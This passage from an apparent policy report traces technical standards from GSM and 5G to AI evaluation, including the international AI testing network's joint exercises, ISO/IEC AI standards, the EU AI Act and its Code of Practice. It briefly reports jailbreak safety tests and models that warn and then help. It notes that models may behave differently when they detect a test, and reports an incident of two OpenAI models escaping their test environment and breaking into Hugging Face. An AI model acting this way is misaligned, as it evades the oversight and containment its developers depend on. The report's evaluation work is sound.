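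A small state would have had even less chance of imposing a protocol. The outcome was convenient for most such states, which could buy equipment made for a world market without designing or testing a security system. Those on the ISO committee also had a vote, but most states were not on it, and a vote is of limited use to a government with nobody qualified to compare two encryption methods.

### Chinese companies and 5G

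China also developed its own mobile phone technology. FierceWireless' *China's wireless encryption standard rejected* links WAPI with TD-SCDMA, a Chinese system also meant to reduce reliance on foreign technology. In 2000 the ITU approved TD-SCDMA as one of five methods for third-generation phones, but it saw very little use outside China.

For 5G, Chinese companies concentrated on influencing a common global standard, and Chinese engineers became important authors of it. They worked in 3GPP, a partnership of standards bodies from Asia, Europe and North America that writes the specifications for mobile networks. In 2016, 3GPP chose a Huawei-backed error-correction method for 5G's control signals and a rival method, backed by Qualcomm and others, for the data itself.

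This depended on many years of research and on companies that could send large teams to the meetings, so a poorer latecomer could not easily copy it. Influence over the text also did not guarantee market access. The United States, Britain and several other countries have restricted Huawei's network equipment on security grounds, although their 5G networks follow the standard that Huawei helped write.

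National differences had also become easier to manage. Marukawa (2014) argued that wars over high-tech standards were becoming less important. One likely reason is that a single device can often support several standards. Temple notes, for example, that very low-power chips made it practical to build phones that used both GSM and third-generation networks. These phones made switching easier because their owners could start using a new network before it covered the whole country.

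### Ownership and open licences

Critics often object that de facto standards lock users into one owner's interests. The owner can charge for patents, withhold technical information or change the design to favour its own products. After the GOSIP requirement ended, NIST observed that users were still largely locked into proprietary systems, which was "not entirely unpleasing to their vendors". Small states are particularly exposed because they cannot pay for an alternative or threaten the owner with the loss of a large market.

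Open licensing can limit this problem. TCP/IP began as one government's project, but no company could charge others for implementing it or withdraw permission to use it. But a free licence does not give every user a say in later versions. In 1992, several leaders of the Internet's standards work recommended considering some OSI technology to fix problems with routing and addresses. Hundreds of engineers protested at a meeting and then removed those leaders. Only people with the expertise and travel money to take part could change the protocols, even though the text was free.

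Companies can also own parts of a formally agreed standard. GSM's designers tried to stop any single patent holder from blocking the system, but the final standard still contained many patents that manufacturers could not avoid (Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen, 2000, *Intellectual property rights, strategic technology agreements and market structure*). Temple writes that the memorandum was meant to give other companies the same patent terms as French and German ones, but did not fully succeed. The main European suppliers licensed their patents to one another, while a newcomer with no patents to trade would probably have had to pay.

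Standards bodies often ask patent owners to license on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, but owners and users disagree about what is reasonable. In 2007, Temple blamed excessive royalty demands for part of the high price of third-generation phones. High royalties are a particular burden in poor countries, where customers can afford only the cheapest handsets. GSM spread widely despite its patents because manufacturers could still obtain licences and sell phones at a profit. Until January 2006, by contrast, outside manufacturers could not see WAPI's encryption method and needed help from those who knew it to build it into a product.

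## The government network for testing advanced AI

Ten governments belong to a network that develops common methods for testing advanced AI. Their joint work has consisted largely of running the same tests and finding out why the results differ. The network's guidance does not call for a commitment like the one made by the operators behind GSM, who promised to build mobile networks to an agreed standard by a fixed date.

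### From AI safety to measurement

The network's members are AI safety institutes and similar public bodies, which test AI systems and study their risks. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, by the American think tank CSIS, the founding document was the Seoul Statement of May 2024, a statement of intent. Germany and Italy signed it but were not among the members that September, when the US government announced that Kenya would be the last to join for the time being.

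The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), whose mission statement described the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. ANSA (2024), the Italian news agency, listed its four priorities as research, testing, guidance and inclusion. NIST's fact sheet for the launch quoted the members' description of the network as a forum meant, among other things, to "encourage a general understanding of and approach to AI safety globally", which is an aim rather than an obligation.

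At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The British technology ministry, DSIT (2025), attributed the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The title *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) implies that others had dropped the word earlier. The American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the British one the AI Security Institute. The network still had the same ten members in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

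### Why three institutes scored one model differently

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a language model from Meta. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. The institutes mainly wanted to compare their methods, and they knew that some of the tests were probably too easy to reveal much about the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores.

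| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, at first | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School mathematics, after corrections | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

For the mathematics test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, yet Singapore's score was 6.5 points lower. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and found two causes. They had set different limits on the length of the model's output, and their programs extracted the final answer differently. A correct solution can count as wrong if the limit cuts it off before the final answer, or if the program accepts only "42" and the model writes "42 apples". After the teams aligned these settings, the gap between the highest and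 lowest scores fell to 1.6 points.

An error like this could change a legal decision. If a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 92%, the model would have been exempt under Singapore's first result but not under the other two. The scores alone would not have shown the cause.

The wider gap on the reading test came from differences in prompting, not from an error. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent time refining its prompts. The American score is a better estimate of what the model can do with skilled prompting, and the other two are probably closer to what a casual user would get. An evaluation standard needs to specify which of these to measure, or at least require evaluators to report which one they chose.

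### How translation and automated graders affected results

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The network tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The English set had 699 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Members produced more than 6,000 translations of these prompts, and Singapore ran the tests. Another AI model graded the responses, then reviewers from the institutes graded them again.

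The reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. The automated grader disagreed with the reviewers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay.

The automated grader and the human reviewer disagreed most often because a model had given a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man at a given address. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what such a test would need. The grader accepted the response because of the warning, while the reviewer rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the act.

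The disagreement rate doesn't show how far the overall score is off. Suppose reviewers accept 75 of 100 responses and the automated grader disagrees with them on 15. If it wrongly accepted all 15, it would report a score of 90%. If it wrongly accepted eight and wrongly rejected seven, it would report 76%, because most of the errors would cancel out.

Literal translation also caused problems, because a request can be harmful in one country and harmless in another. Canada's reviewers, who handled Cantonese, noted that one prompt meant to test misuse involved the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping a Canadian user copy the poem would not have been wrong.

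The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The network ran them in nine languages, adding Hindi and leaving out Cantonese and Malay. On average, reviewers judged that one model acted safely in about 46% of cases and the other in about 23%. These rates are much lower than those for chat responses, but the models and tasks also differed.

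Translation could now break the test itself, because members had to translate parts of the simulated tools' code as well as the tasks. If they translated a customer's name in the task but not in the tool, the agent might not find the customer. For some harmless tasks, a technical failure counted as a fail, so a low score in one language could mean that a tool didn't work rather than that the agent was dangerous.

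Singapore used two automated graders this time. The larger disagreed with the reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language. The smaller, whose developer says it supports only English, disagreed on 23% to 41%. Both graders were usually more lenient than the reviewers, for example when they passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. But both were stricter in Mandarin, so an evaluator could not correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

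The original instructions asked the graders to work out whether each task was malicious, although the testers already knew. The graders sometimes got this wrong, for example by classifying a transfer of money from stolen accounts as harmless. To remove this source of error, French testers wrote new instructions without this step and tried them on a model running on their own computers.

In separate hacking tests, Australia, the EU and the United Kingdom varied the settings for two other models. Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, significantly reduced one model's success rate but not the other's. Seah and colleagues identify the affected model as Model E, but the short summary in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists Model F. The detailed results in the full report support Model E, so anyone who relied on the summary would probably choose settings for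 the wrong model.

### Who designed and ran the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the three exercises. The table covers the second and third, because the report on the first lists only that exercise's three leaders. The last column shows how many people the third report credits from each member.

| Member | February 2025 | July 2025 | People credited, July 2025 |
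|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led; ran main tests | Led; ran main tests | 12 |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran hacking tests | Led and ran hacking tests | 11 |
| Japan | Co-led; ran own tests | Translated and graded | 3 |
| Australia | Ran own tests | Ran hacking tests | 14 |
| France | Supplied a hacking benchmark | Supplied tasks; ran own tests | 6 |
| South Korea | Translated and graded | Ran own tests | 7 |
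| European Union | Gave input | Ran hacking tests | 4 |
| Canada | Translated and graded | Translated and graded | 9 |
| Kenya | Graded and analysed Kiswahili | Supplied tasks; translated and graded | 4 |
| United States | Gave input | Did not take part | 0 |

The United States led the first exercise but did not take part in the third. Japan AISI's announcement of the reports mentions ten countries, but the third report names only nine participants. The hacking tests still used American work, CAISI's version of Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks.

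The number of names credited roughly indicates how much effort an institute put into this one exercise, not the size of its staff or budget. Japan has one fewer name than Kenya, though it is a far richer country. Australia has the most names partly because it drew on outside researchers, including some from CSIRO's Data61 and the Gradient Institute, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

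Singapore has the smallest population of any member but helped lead all three exercises. This fits Olson and Zeckhauser's theory if Singapore values shared test methods highly. Singapore also gained influence over the method by writing the guides for human reviewers and running the main tests using its own software, Moonshot.

Kenya contributed work that the leaders could not easily have done themselves. For the third exercise, it wrote ten tasks on phishing, impersonation and other fraud, along with the tools those tasks required. France was the only other member outside the leadership to supply new tasks. Kenya's reviewers also judged the Kiswahili responses and helped analyse the hacking transcripts.

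Adan and colleagues argue that Kenya still had little control, and call the arrangement "extractive collaboration". The reports don't record Kenya running any models, and others set the rules for scoring its tasks. But Canada, a wealthy country, didn't run models either, and Adan and colleagues accept that both countries may have chosen their roles.

They also point out that in the third exercise the automated graders did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and that the participants best placed to notice this had the least control over the graders. The second exercise does not fit this pattern. Its grader did worst in Japanese, although Japan was a co-leader, and agreed with the reviewers on at least 95% of Kiswahili responses.

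Kenya gained experience, credited authorship and a test that covers frauds its citizens may face. It could also repeat parts of the second exercise, because the network published the datasets and Moonshot is free to use. That would require computing power, and Adan and colleagues found no public record that Kenya's institute has its own. They also found no documented right for Kenya to rerun the third exercise or reuse its material.

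The results are less useful to governments than they could be. In Kiswahili, the scores of the two models in the second exercise differed by up to 31 percentage points. That gap would interest a ministry in Nairobi or Dar es Salaam choosing an AI assistant, but the report doesn't disclose which score belongs to which model.

Members have continued some of this work in smaller groups. Singapore and South Korea followed up the third exercise with a joint study, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), of how agents leak data during 12 routine office and web tasks. Unlike India under the OECD system, Kenya has no commercial incentive to start running tests, because the network's guidance does not provide for members to accept one another's results.

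### What the guidance asks evaluators to do

In February 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a preliminary consensus of eight points in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their objectives, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and consider different languages and cultures. The network completed more detailed guidance, *Best Practice*, that July.

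The July guidance is for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations have developed. It covers existing tests that a program or another AI model can grade, mostly tests of what a model can do. It doesn't explain how to build a test or interpret the results. It excludes tests of safeguards, studies of whether AI helps people do harmful things, and most of the specific problems of testing agents. It therefore fits the first joint exercise much better than the later two, although the guidance says that many of its practices also apply to agents.

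Suppose a laboratory in Nairobi has 400 medical questions in Kiswahili and wants to know how well a model answers them. Under the guidance, the laboratory first writes down why it is running the test and exactly what it wants to measure, such as knowledge of drug doses rather than general medical skill. It then checks that the questions measure this, that they are neither too easy nor too hard, and that the model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

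It then divides the questions into three sets: a handful to try out the test, 70% to 80% to improve the instructions and settings, and the other 20% to 30% for the result it reports. Without this separation, it might tailor the instructions to the questions it uses for the final score. But if the final set has only 100 of 400 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, compared with about 4.5 if all 400 were used. The guidance treats these percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions usually matters more. An English test with thousands of questions can set some aside more easily than a small test in Kiswahili.

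Next, the laboratory runs a small trial and compares the result with published scores for the same model. In 2024, this check might have alerted Singapore to its low mathematics score. In the full test, the laboratory asks each question several times. If it uses an automated grader, it compares a sample of the grades with human ones.

The laboratory's report should give the settings, the company that hosted the model, whether the safeguards were on, and the uncertainty in the score. The laboratory should also record the exact version of the model and keep complete logs. If the model's output includes a remark that it seems to be in a test, the laboratory should report that, since the model may behave differently in normal use.

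The guidance leaves open whether less resource-intensive versions of tests are good practice, and which steps evaluators should prioritize when they lack the resources for all of them. Governments with little capability most need these answers. France's institute has suggested that they first identify the decision a test will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something. Canada's institute has written about what evaluators should disclose, and Singapore's about how to test complete AI systems. These papers give the views of single institutes, not an agreed position.

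The July guidance largely omits one of February's points, testing across languages and cultures. It has no section on the topic, even though members had devoted much of their joint work to it.

### CAISI's draft and the lack of commitments

Much of the guidance builds on American work. By February 2026 CAISI had released a draft of *Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2) for public comment. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including this draft. The July guidance relies on the draft for three design principles: results should be comparable, tests should resemble real use, and evaluators should control costs. It also refers readers to the draft for details on choosing tests, settings and scoring methods.

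The network's version covers the needs of third-party evaluators in more detail, especially how to elicit a model's capabilities. For elicitation, it uses a British protocol that divides the questions into three sets. Its examples of software come from Britain and Singapore. The three institutes that led the first exercise thus supplied much of the method, as the FDA had done for the OECD's rules on laboratories. The members agreed on the text by consensus, but the most capable institutes were already following parts of it.

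The guidance lists what evaluators "should" do, but it contains no promise by any member to apply it. It has no equivalent of NATO's six responses, so there are no ratifications or reservations to count. Its adoption will depend on whether evaluators choose to follow it or a government writes it into a contract or law. Industry has taken some notice of the network's earlier work. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, cites the report on the second exercise, but the citation doesn't show that any company has changed its tests.

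### What the network gained and lost by narrowing its aims

The narrower focus probably made agreement easier. Governments can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability while disagreeing about how much of that ability is acceptable. The OECD's chemical system separates data from decisions in the same way. NIST says CAISI takes part in the network to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Given those aims, the US government might well have refused to sign a joint statement on acceptable AI risks, but it helped write a guide to measurement.

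The timing fits this explanation. The United States missed the exercise in July 2025, then hosted the December meeting at which the network changed its name, and a US draft became a main source for the guidance. The timing doesn't prove that the new focus kept the United States involved, since CAISI may have missed the exercise for unrelated reasons.

The case against the change is that measurement alone makes nobody safer. Two members could follow the July guidance, both find that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, and do nothing. The founding members wanted common approaches to interpreting tests, but the guidance leaves interpretation out. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, had urged members to seek consensus on safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies set out how they will manage serious risks.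 The comparison with chemicals is also weaker than it looks, because chemical regulators already have laws that let them restrict a product after reading the data.

This criticism is right about what the guidance lacks, but it can overstate what the members gave up. The network's founding aims did not bind them to any limit on AI risk, and its first exercise was already about methods rather than safety results. The members did lose an ambition, which matters because they are now less likely to use the network to agree on which results should stop a release.

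### How far the network reaches without China

China, one of the leading developers of AI, is not a member. Members can still test Chinese models that anyone can download, and they can test other models in Mandarin, as Australia and Singapore did. But no member has legal authority over developers in China, so the network is poorly placed to get access to their models before release. If those models pose risks that cross borders, members cannot reduce those risks by testing their own models more strictly.

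Countries outside the network could receive two sets of test results. Suppose Indonesia wants to compare an American model with a Chinese one, and each comes with a test report from the country that made it. If the results differed, finding out why could require the United States and China to share code and transcripts, as the three institutes did in 2024. That would be much harder for governments that distrust each other.

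The guidance is public, so China could adopt it without joining the network, just as engineers anywhere could use TCP/IP. But China has less reason to do so because it had no part in the drafting and the United States describes its own participation as a way to counter authoritarian influence. Chinese AI evaluators could instead keep using their own methods at home, as China did with WAPI.

The network has other large gaps besides China. It has no member from South America and only one from Africa. It tested models in Hindi and Telugu without India, where most speakers of both languages live.

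## Formal AI standards and European law

The testing network's best-practice document is not binding on governments. Standards from ISO and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are also voluntary, but trade law gives them some weight, and a legislature can reward companies for following formal standards. The European Union has gone furthest in tying AI law to technical standards. By late 2026 it had begun to enforce parts of its AI law, but only one of the standards it had ordered was in place.

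### How ISO and IEC write AI standards

ISO and IEC write AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. Its parent committee, JTC 1, set it up at a 2017 meeting in Vladivostok, according to JTC 1's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024). ISO lists the American standards institute, ANSI, as SC 42's secretariat. The members are national standards bodies with one vote each, so Luxembourg's vote counts as much as China's. Participating members must vote on drafts and can send experts to the working groups. Observing members receive the documents and may comment. Organizations such as the European Commission, the WTO and MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, can read the documents but have no vote.

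In December 2020, SC 42 had 31 participating and 16 observing members, according to an archived ISO page. ISO had about 165 members at the time, so roughly 70% had neither role.

The two organizations' procedural rules, the ISO/IEC Directives, set out the stages:

1. **Proposal.** Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must support a new project, and in a committee of this size at least five must promise experts.
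2. **Drafting.** A working group writes the text and revises it until the committee reaches consensus.
3. **Enquiry.** National bodies inside and outside the committee vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
4. **Final vote.** The same thresholds apply, but the committee can skip this stage if the enquiry led to no technical changes.

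Suppose 24 participating members vote on a draft, 17 for and 7 against. That is 71% in favour, which is enough. If six other national bodies also vote and two of them oppose the draft, 9 of the 30 votes are against, or 30%, and it fails. A country outside the committee can therefore help block a draft, although it has little chance of shaping one.

The whole process usually takes about three years, so a test of an AI model may become too easy for better models before it is published. A technical specification, a less formal document, needs only the committee's approval and can come out sooner.

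SC 42 had published six standards by December 2020. iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a page in a commercial catalogue, later gave the total as 45. ISO doesn't require national bodies to adopt these standards or to report who uses them, so there are no implementation figures like NATO's.

### Why domestic organization matters

The standard work on influence in ISO and IEC is *The New Global Rulers* (2011), by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli. They surveyed American and European companies and found that technical skill and economic weight were not enough to give a company influence. It also needs to hear about a proposal early, while the text is still easy to change, and to have a national body that can present a united position.

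Germany and other European countries each have one national standards body with close links to industry, which suits an international system where each country is represented by a single member. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organizations that ANSI coordinates only loosely. American companies therefore tended to learn of new standards work later and to have less influence than the size of the US economy would suggest. Büthe and Mattli call a good fit between domestic and international arrangements "institutional complementarity".

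Part of a state's capability is therefore organizational, and organization costs much less than a laboratory. A small country whose ministry, universities and companies meet regularly could use its single vote more effectively than a richer country where they don't. But the survey covered wealthy economies, so it can't show how far good organization makes up for having few experts to send. The American disadvantage may also be smaller in AI, where American companies lead the field.

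### The WTO rule on international standards

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives international standards legal weight. A government that regulates a product must use the relevant international standard, if one exists, as a basis for the regulation, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate goal such as national security or the protection of health. Under the agreement, developing countries should not be expected to use international standards, including test methods, that don't suit their development, financial and trade needs.

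A dispute over sardines shows how the rule can help a smaller state. The EU let sellers use the name "sardines" for only one species, which is common in European waters. Peru exported another species, which an international food standard allowed sellers to call sardines with a qualifier such as "Pacific". In 2002 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that Peru had to prove that the international standard would meet the EU's aims, and that Peru had done so, so the EU had to change its regulation.

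The rule has less force for AI. It doesn't oblige any government to regulate, and it has no effect if no relevant standard exists. It also applies to goods, whereas a chatbot used over the internet is probably a service, and WTO law is weaker on this point for services.

### Standards for managing organizations and testing systems

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), covers the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organization uses to manage AI. An auditor can certify a company against it without measuring what any of the company's models can do. Other SC 42 documents do cover testing.

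| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measuring how well a system classifies things | Published 2022 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Assessing the robustness of neural networks with formal methods | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TS 25058 | Evaluating the quality of AI systems | Published 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave | In development in 2025 |
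| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Quality of systems that answer written prompts | In development in 2025 |

The first of these would let a hospital compare two programs that sort X-rays, because both makers would calculate error rates in the same way. The second helps determine whether a small change to an image, such as making it brighter, could change the program's answer. Red teaming is closest to the work of the AI safety institutes, but a general guide to it need not specify any particular danger.

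None of the six defines a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or can carry out a cyberattack on its own. A government can therefore write its own tests for these capabilities without departing from any of the six, but they contain no such test to copy if it lacks the ability to write one.

### European harmonised standards and their delays

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Its requirements are broad. For example, high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail.

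Two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards through their national members. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks each standard against the AI Act. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which creates a presumption of conformity. A company that follows the cited standard doesn't have to prove that its method is good enough, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. The company may use another method, but then has to prove that the method is good enough.

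CEN's members come from more than 30 countries, including some outside the EU, such as Serbia and Türkiye. They must adopt every European standard as a national one and withdraw any conflicting national standards. A country can therefore adopt the whole set without having drafted any of it, although the standards have no special legal effect there unless its own law provides for it.

The Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, a group on AI standards, blames the complexity of the work, limited resources and the need for agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart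 in existing international work, so the committee couldn't simply adopt SC 42's texts. Smith describes heated arguments among hundreds of experts over working methods and who could take part.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. They asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. This was a reasonable way to save time, but it favoured organizations that could already afford to attend. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant had separately raised concerns with the Commission about the transparency of the process and the mix of experts. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

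By then the delay had led the EU to amend the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in preparing standards and establishing national authorities as reasons for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. Rules for uses such as recruitment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of rules would have applied.

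*La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced the first harmonised standard, EN 18286, on 19 October 2026. This was 18 months after the original deadline. The standard covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems, so, like ISO/IEC 42001, it deals more with how an organization is managed than with how its systems are tested. One of the world's richest regions needed this long with hundreds of experts, so a government with five or six experts would do better to wait and reuse the result.

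### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It relies instead on a voluntary Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has three chapters (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while the safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

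The safety chapter names four risks that a signatory company must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company evaluates the model before release, making a serious effort to bring out everything the model can do. It compares the estimated risk with levels it set in advance in its safety framework, then sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

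The Code does not prescribe particular tests or a pass mark. Two companies could use different tests for whether a model helps with biological weapons, accept different levels of risk, and both comply. The Code is therefore closer to a set of duties about evaluation than to an evaluation standard. Its text also needs interpretation. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) is devoted entirely to one commitment, which covers who inside a company must oversee, own, monitor and check its risks.

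Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, but they don't get the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would give. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could still expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

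About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, according to Kroet (2025). The Commission's list now has 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the other chapters for "overreach", according to TechInformed. TechInformed found no Chinese companies on the first list, and no major Chinese developer is on the current one. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act (Kroet, 2025). Meta and the Chinese companies must still obey the Act if they offer models in Europe, but they have to show their compliance in some other way.

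### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* puts the number of recipients at over 30. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The Commission did not name the recipients and left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them,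 according to Nemko's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which several campaign groups and researchers asked the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. This suggests that the Commission had not yet taken these steps. The signatories also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

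One incident lends some support to their complaint. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

The EU has few people to check such declarations. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 staff in the evaluation unit, or about one for each company that received a request. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar number for all AI safety staff in the office. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 national governments had notified the Commission of their contact point for market surveillance, though the deadline was the previous August.

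Smaller members still benefit from the central office. Malta doesn't need anyone who can test a frontier model for hacking ability, because the AI Office is responsible for that across the EU. But as with the shared aviation authority in the Eastern Caribbean, poor work by the office would affect every member.

### Whether market access will carry the rules abroad

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread through markets. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and if making one version of its product is cheaper than making two, it follows those rules everywhere. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung argued in 2022 that parts of the EU's AI rules were likely to have this effect.

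The signatures are some evidence for this, since most of the leading American developers accepted the safety chapter even though their government objected to the pressure. A safety evaluation is also hard to confine to one region because a company usually offers the same model in many countries. If it tests the model for European regulators, the result also holds for users in Nairobi.

Safeguards are easier than tests to confine to Europe. Suppose a company earns €1 billion a year in Europe and the required tests cost €50 million. It will run the tests and stay. Now suppose the tests lead to a filter. Applying the filter everywhere would cost the company €100 million in lost business outside Europe, while restricting it to European users would cost only €10 million. The company would save €90 million by restricting it, so the rest of the world would benefit from the tests but not from the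 filter. Companies can also leave Europe out altogether. In 2024, Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models gave no rights to companies based in the EU.

It is also unclear how much the Code changed what companies do. Several signatories already had safety frameworks of their own, so Downs and colleagues would ask which tests exist only because of the Code. It is similarly unclear how much the European market influences laws elsewhere. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, resembles the EU's AI Act in places, but the legislature may have borrowed those ideas without any pressure from the European market.

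The Commission does not seem to be relying on market access alone. Uuk reports that it had failed to persuade President Trump to back a global AI pact and was pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

Even if the effect is strong, it reaches companies more than governments. The threat of losing flights to America or Europe gave foreign governments a reason to improve their own aviation authorities. The AI rules put no such pressure on a ministry in Jakarta or Nairobi. The Code also gives the ministry no right to see the company's report to the AI Office. The company has to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to manage the risks. The ministry's officials therefore learn little about how to test a model, though the country's citizens may get one that is better tested.

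### China's national standards

China is a participating member of SC 42 and hosted the committee's first full meeting in Beijing in 2018. Chinese and American experts can therefore work on the same texts in the committee, which they can't do in the government testing network.

At home, China has gone further than the EU in setting numerical requirements. In 2024 its national committee on cybersecurity standards, TC260, issued safety requirements for generative AI services, which became the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654, the following year. The 2024 document requires a provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. These are its main tests:

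| Test | Minimum number of questions | Required result |
|---|---|---|
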